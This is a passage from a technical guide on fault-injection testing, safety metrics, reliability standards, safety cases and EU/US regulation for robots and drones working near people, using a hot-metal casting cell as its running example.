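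A common starting point is to make the buffer as wide as the flight is high. In the Durham accident, a fault sent the drone off course and made it climb, and it came down at least 110 metres from the edge of the show. A buffer based on the planned height could therefore have been too narrow.

In the United States, operators need individual permission to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a February report to Congress, an operator must obtain a waiver or exemption from the FAA and show, among other things, how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace this case-by-case system with standing requirements for operators and their drones. Operators need a waiver or exemption until a final rule is in force, so they should check the rule's status before planning a service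 around it.

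## Testing the checks and fallbacks

Before a robot starts work near people, someone has to decide whether its checks and fallbacks are good enough. That person needs results from tests in which engineers cause failures on purpose, because a demonstration in which everything goes well may not trigger any of the checks or fallbacks.

### The order of testing

Testing starts with single parts, because a failure in the complete system can have dozens of possible causes:

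1. Test each condition against its sensor.
2. Test each fallback from the worst state in which it may start.
3. Test combinations of faults.
4. Test the whole system in simulation, then on hardware, then in limited service.

In the casting cell, the condition "tray empty" passes when the weight sensor reads below 50 grams. The tester puts 40 and then 60 grams on the tray, followed by a glove and a resting hand, and repeats this with the tray hot and the machine vibrating. The tester also unplugs the sensor, because if the software then reads 0 grams, it would treat a broken sensor as an empty tray. All these results need to be checked against a reference from outside the robot, such as a calibrated weight or a video that a person reviews.

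The worst state differs between fallbacks. For a stop, it is usually full speed with the heaviest casting and the arm stretched out. For the 10-centimetre rise in step 5, it is the lowest point, with the casting already touching something. A test of a delivery drone's return home should start with the battery exactly at its trigger level, the strongest permitted headwind and the parcel still on board. Engineers can search for such states in simulation and then reproduce them on the machine.

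Twelve single faults can combine into 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, so there is rarely time to test every combination. Testing should start with pairs of faults that have a common cause, such as dirt on a sensor that the planner and the monitor share.

Simulation can cover thousands of cases, including ones that would injure someone in a physical test. Hardware tests then reveal what the simulator left out, such as glare, worn brakes or a slow network. Tests of the casting cell can start with cold castings and a dummy hand, move on to hot castings with nobody at the bench, and only then include a trained worker. Limited service means running one cell at reduced speed, with a supervisor and written rules for ending the trial. Those rules should require ending it after any unsafe action.

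When a gripper, threshold or model changes, testing of the affected parts starts again from the first step. Gao and colleagues separate the release of a newly trained model from its activation on a robot and require validation before release, which prevents an automatic update from putting an untested model into use overnight. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping contracts under version control too, because they have to change with the model and its working conditions.

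### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and recording how the system responds. The matrix below covers five faults in the casting cell, and its limits are illustrative.

| Fault | How the tester causes it | Required response | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading | Freeze the tray sensor at 0 g and put a wooden block on the tray | Step 5 detects early contact, raises the arm 10 cm and keeps the grip | Force on the block stays below 140 N |
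| Late message | Hold back the scanner's messages for 0.5 s while a dummy enters during step 4 | The software treats the old reading as missing and stops the arm | Braking starts within 0.2 s of the last fresh reading |
| Dropped part | Open the gripper by remote control during step 4, with a cold casting | The arm stops and warns of loose hot metal | No further movement and no retry |
| Person entering | Move a dummy into the outer zone at 1.6 m/s during step 5 | The arm rises 10 cm, keeps the grip and stops | The rise ends before the dummy reaches the tray |
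| Failure during the fallback | Cut the motor power 3 cm into that rise | The brakes hold the arm, the jaws hold the casting and an alarm sounds | A coworker can free a dummy hand with the manual release |

In the first test, the "tray empty" check passes although the tray is occupied. The test shows whether the contact limit alone can protect a hand.

The late message tests software that proofs often leave out. Benjumea and colleagues, for example, did not verify the processing of sensor data or the software that carries messages between the robot's programs. The sensor itself has to timestamp each reading, because if the receiving software does so on arrival, a reading that is half a second old will look fresh.

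Tests should introduce each fault at the start, in the middle and near the end of every step. Five faults, six steps and three moments give 90 cases, minus those that make no sense, such as dropping a casting before the robot has grasped it.

A pass can be misleading in two ways. The injected fault may never have reached the software, so testers should count a run only if the log shows that it did. Or the safety-rated stop may have halted the arm before the contract's fallback could act. In that case, testers have to repeat the run with the stop disconnected, a dummy at the bench and everyone outside a fence. Afterwards, they must reconnect the stop and remove the tools that falsify readings, because a disconnected stop or false readings would be dangerous in service.

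### What to measure

Six measures together give a fair picture:

- Unsafe actions executed: fault trials in which an action started or continued although a safety condition was in fact false.
- Missed detections: fault trials in which the system did not report the condition that the tester broke, or reported it too late.
- False stops per hour: refusals and stops without a real fault, per hour of ordinary work.
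- Time to the safe state: the time from the start of the fault until the robot is in a safe state.
- Fallback success: the share of fallbacks that reach the safe state and keep the robot there.
- Tasks completed: the share of ordinary tasks that the robot finishes correctly.

The next table compares three imaginary robots in 200 fault trials and 1,000 ordinary cycles over 16 hours. The first refuses every task without reading a sensor, and the second has no checks.

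| Measure | Refuses everything | No checks | Design under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions executed | 0 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Missed detections | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| False stops per hour | 62.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Time to the safe state | Not measurable | Not measurable | Median 0.7 s, slowest 2.9 s |
| Fallback success | No fallbacks | No fallbacks | 190 of 194 |
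| Tasks completed | 0 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 | 985 of 1,000 |

A robot that refuses every task gets the best score for avoiding unsafe actions, but it is useless. A benchmark that contains only hazardous tasks, like SafeGate's 30 simulated scenarios, can't be used to distinguish such a robot from a good one.

The design under test isn't ready either. Its two unsafe actions need an explanation, and if they involved a hand under the casting, completed tasks can't make up for them. Testers should therefore list results separately for each hazard. The slowest time also matters more than the median, since a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.6 metres in 2.9 seconds.

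The results should also include the number of times a person had to help. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may cut costs, but withholding necessary help can reduce safety. A team that tries to lower this number could end up with a robot that guesses instead of asking for help when it needs it.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

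(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow at 500 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | About 5% | 25 a day |
| 100 | About 3% | 15 a day |
| 21,000 | About 0.014% | One every two weeks |

The first row matches the number of AKR's trials in the physics simulation, the middle row matches the number of SafeGate's unsafe commands, and the last row matches the number of AKR's trials in the sampled world. The last column applies the bounds to the casting cell only as an illustration.

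Simulated trials can bound only the risks that the simulator models. In AKR's 21,000 simulated trials, every observation was correct, so the trials can't bound the risk from a dirty lens. More runs would lower the bound on simulated risk without making the simulator more realistic.

If the tester staged a hazard in each of the 100 trials, the 3% is a bound on failures per hazard. At a bench where a worker enters the zone 40 times a day, that bound still allows about one failure a day. Staged hazards test the fallback better than ordinary runs, in which it may never start.

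Trials with the same casting, lighting and hand position aren't independent, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one. The team can't leave out a failed run. One failure in 100 trials raises the bound to about 4.7%, and if the team changes the software in response, the trial count for the new version starts again at zero.

### Reliability levels for safety-rated functions

Two standards define how reliable a safety-rated function must be. ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machines, has five performance levels, from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions in frequent or continuous use, both standards relate the level to the average rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to protect anyone.

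| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

SIL 4 is for systems whose failure could cause a disaster, and machines don't normally need it.

The engineer chooses the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. In the casting cell, the burn could be serious and the worker is exposed all day. ISO 13849's general method then gives level d if the worker could usually avoid the contact, and level e if not. For some robot functions, ISO 10218:2025 sets the level directly.

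Nobody can prove level d by testing alone. The rule of three also works for hours, so showing that a machine fails less than once in a million hours would take three million hours without a failure, or about 342 years for one machine. Engineers instead calculate the rate from data on the components. They also consider whether a second channel takes over when the first fails, how many faults the self-tests detect, and whether one cause could disable both channels. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards control its faults by regulating how developers specify, write, review and test it.

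A learned monitor seldom meets these requirements. If a camera model misses 1% of hands, which would be a good result, and a hand enters the zone five times an hour, the model fails to protect someone 0.05 times an hour, 50,000 times the upper limit for level d. This comparison is rough because the limit applies to random hardware faults, and a missed hand is a fault of the model itself. The model also falls short of the software requirements. Nobody can describe every possible image of a hand, so a reviewer has no complete specification to check the model against. A second copy of the model doesn't help if both copies miss the same hand, such as one in a dark glove.

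A learned monitor can still add protection if it can only request extra stops. The safety-rated scanner then works as before, and the monitor must not be able to cancel or delay the scanner's stop.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a claim, such as "the arm does not press hot metal against a hand". The engineer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the scanner detects a person in time, that the arm rises fast enough and that the gripper holds the casting if the power fails. Each smaller claim needs evidence from a test, a calculation or a proof, and a statement of the assumptions behind it.

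A proof can establish less than the original requirement demands. Benjumea and colleagues wrote their safety rule in structured English and used a tool to translate such rules into temporal logic, which lets a reviewer trace each proof back to a requirement. The rule requires an immediate stop, but the proof sets no deadline, so a safety case also needs measured stopping times.

Another common gap is a lack of evidence for the whole system, even when there is good evidence for each part. Zheng and colleagues write that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the complete system fails safely in unforeseen conditions, and they list combining different kinds of evidence as an open research problem. Some problems arise when one component passes information to another. For example, a camera model may give only a 60% probability that the bench is clear, but if it passes on just the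 word "clear", the planner will treat this as a fact. Zheng and colleagues propose that each output include its uncertainty, its evidence, and the time and place for which it is valid, and that a component report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold.

Safety cases also tend to omit what people do after the installation. Workers may tape over a sensor that causes too many false stops, or move the trimming stool closer to the tray. If nobody listed a hazard, the safety case won't have a claim about it. Because the team that wrote the case usually wants to release the robot, it may have collected only supporting evidence. For each claim, a reviewer can ask what test could have shown it to be false, and whether anyone ran that test.

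### The law in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Dealers may still sell machines that were lawfully on the market before that date. The regulation does not cover aircraft, so the delivery drone falls mainly under aviation law.

Manufacturers of most machines may assess their own products. The Regulation requires an outside body to assess a safety component, or a safety system built into a machine, if it relies on machine learning to protect people and its behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". A learned hand detector that stops the arm probably needs this assessment, but a VLA that only moves castings does not, because it performs no safety function. An ordinary scanner that detects people is on a separate list, and its manufacturer may assess it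 without an outside body if it follows harmonised standards (those the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements.

The word "probably" is necessary because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term may cover only systems that continue to learn in use, which would exclude a detector whose training ended in the laboratory. The introductory text partly supports this reading, since it exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only for certain automated functions. But it also justifies the outside assessment by characteristics such as dependence on data and opacity, which a fixed model has too. Intertek (2025), a company that certifies products, considers the term much broader than many technologists assume. Intertek could gain business from a broad reading, but a manufacturer who chooses the narrow one risks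 having to repeat the approval, so asking an assessment body early is sensible.

Several of the Regulation's technical requirements affect the design of checks and fallbacks:

- Users must be able to test the safety functions where possible, with any special equipment the manufacturer has to supply.
- A loss of power or of the network connection must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must not drop what it is holding.
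- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine designed to work with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Such a machine must also record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the data must be kept for a year.

The power-cut test in the matrix addresses the second requirement, and failure records can supply part of the data for the last one.

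A factory that changes a machine can also take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the manufacturer did not plan the change, and the change creates or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary. Replacing the VLA could have this effect if the new model moved the arm in ways that required another guard and a modified safety control system.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of technical requirements for machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery to the part of the Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on workplace safety, concludes that in principle manufacturers won't need a separate AI Act assessment for their machines.

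The European Commission must still add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover areas such as risk management, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The Omnibus did not postpone the Machinery Regulation itself, and a later paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives 20 January 2027 as its start date. From that day, a learned hand detector that counts as self-evolving will need outside assessment, even if the additional AI requirements are not ready.
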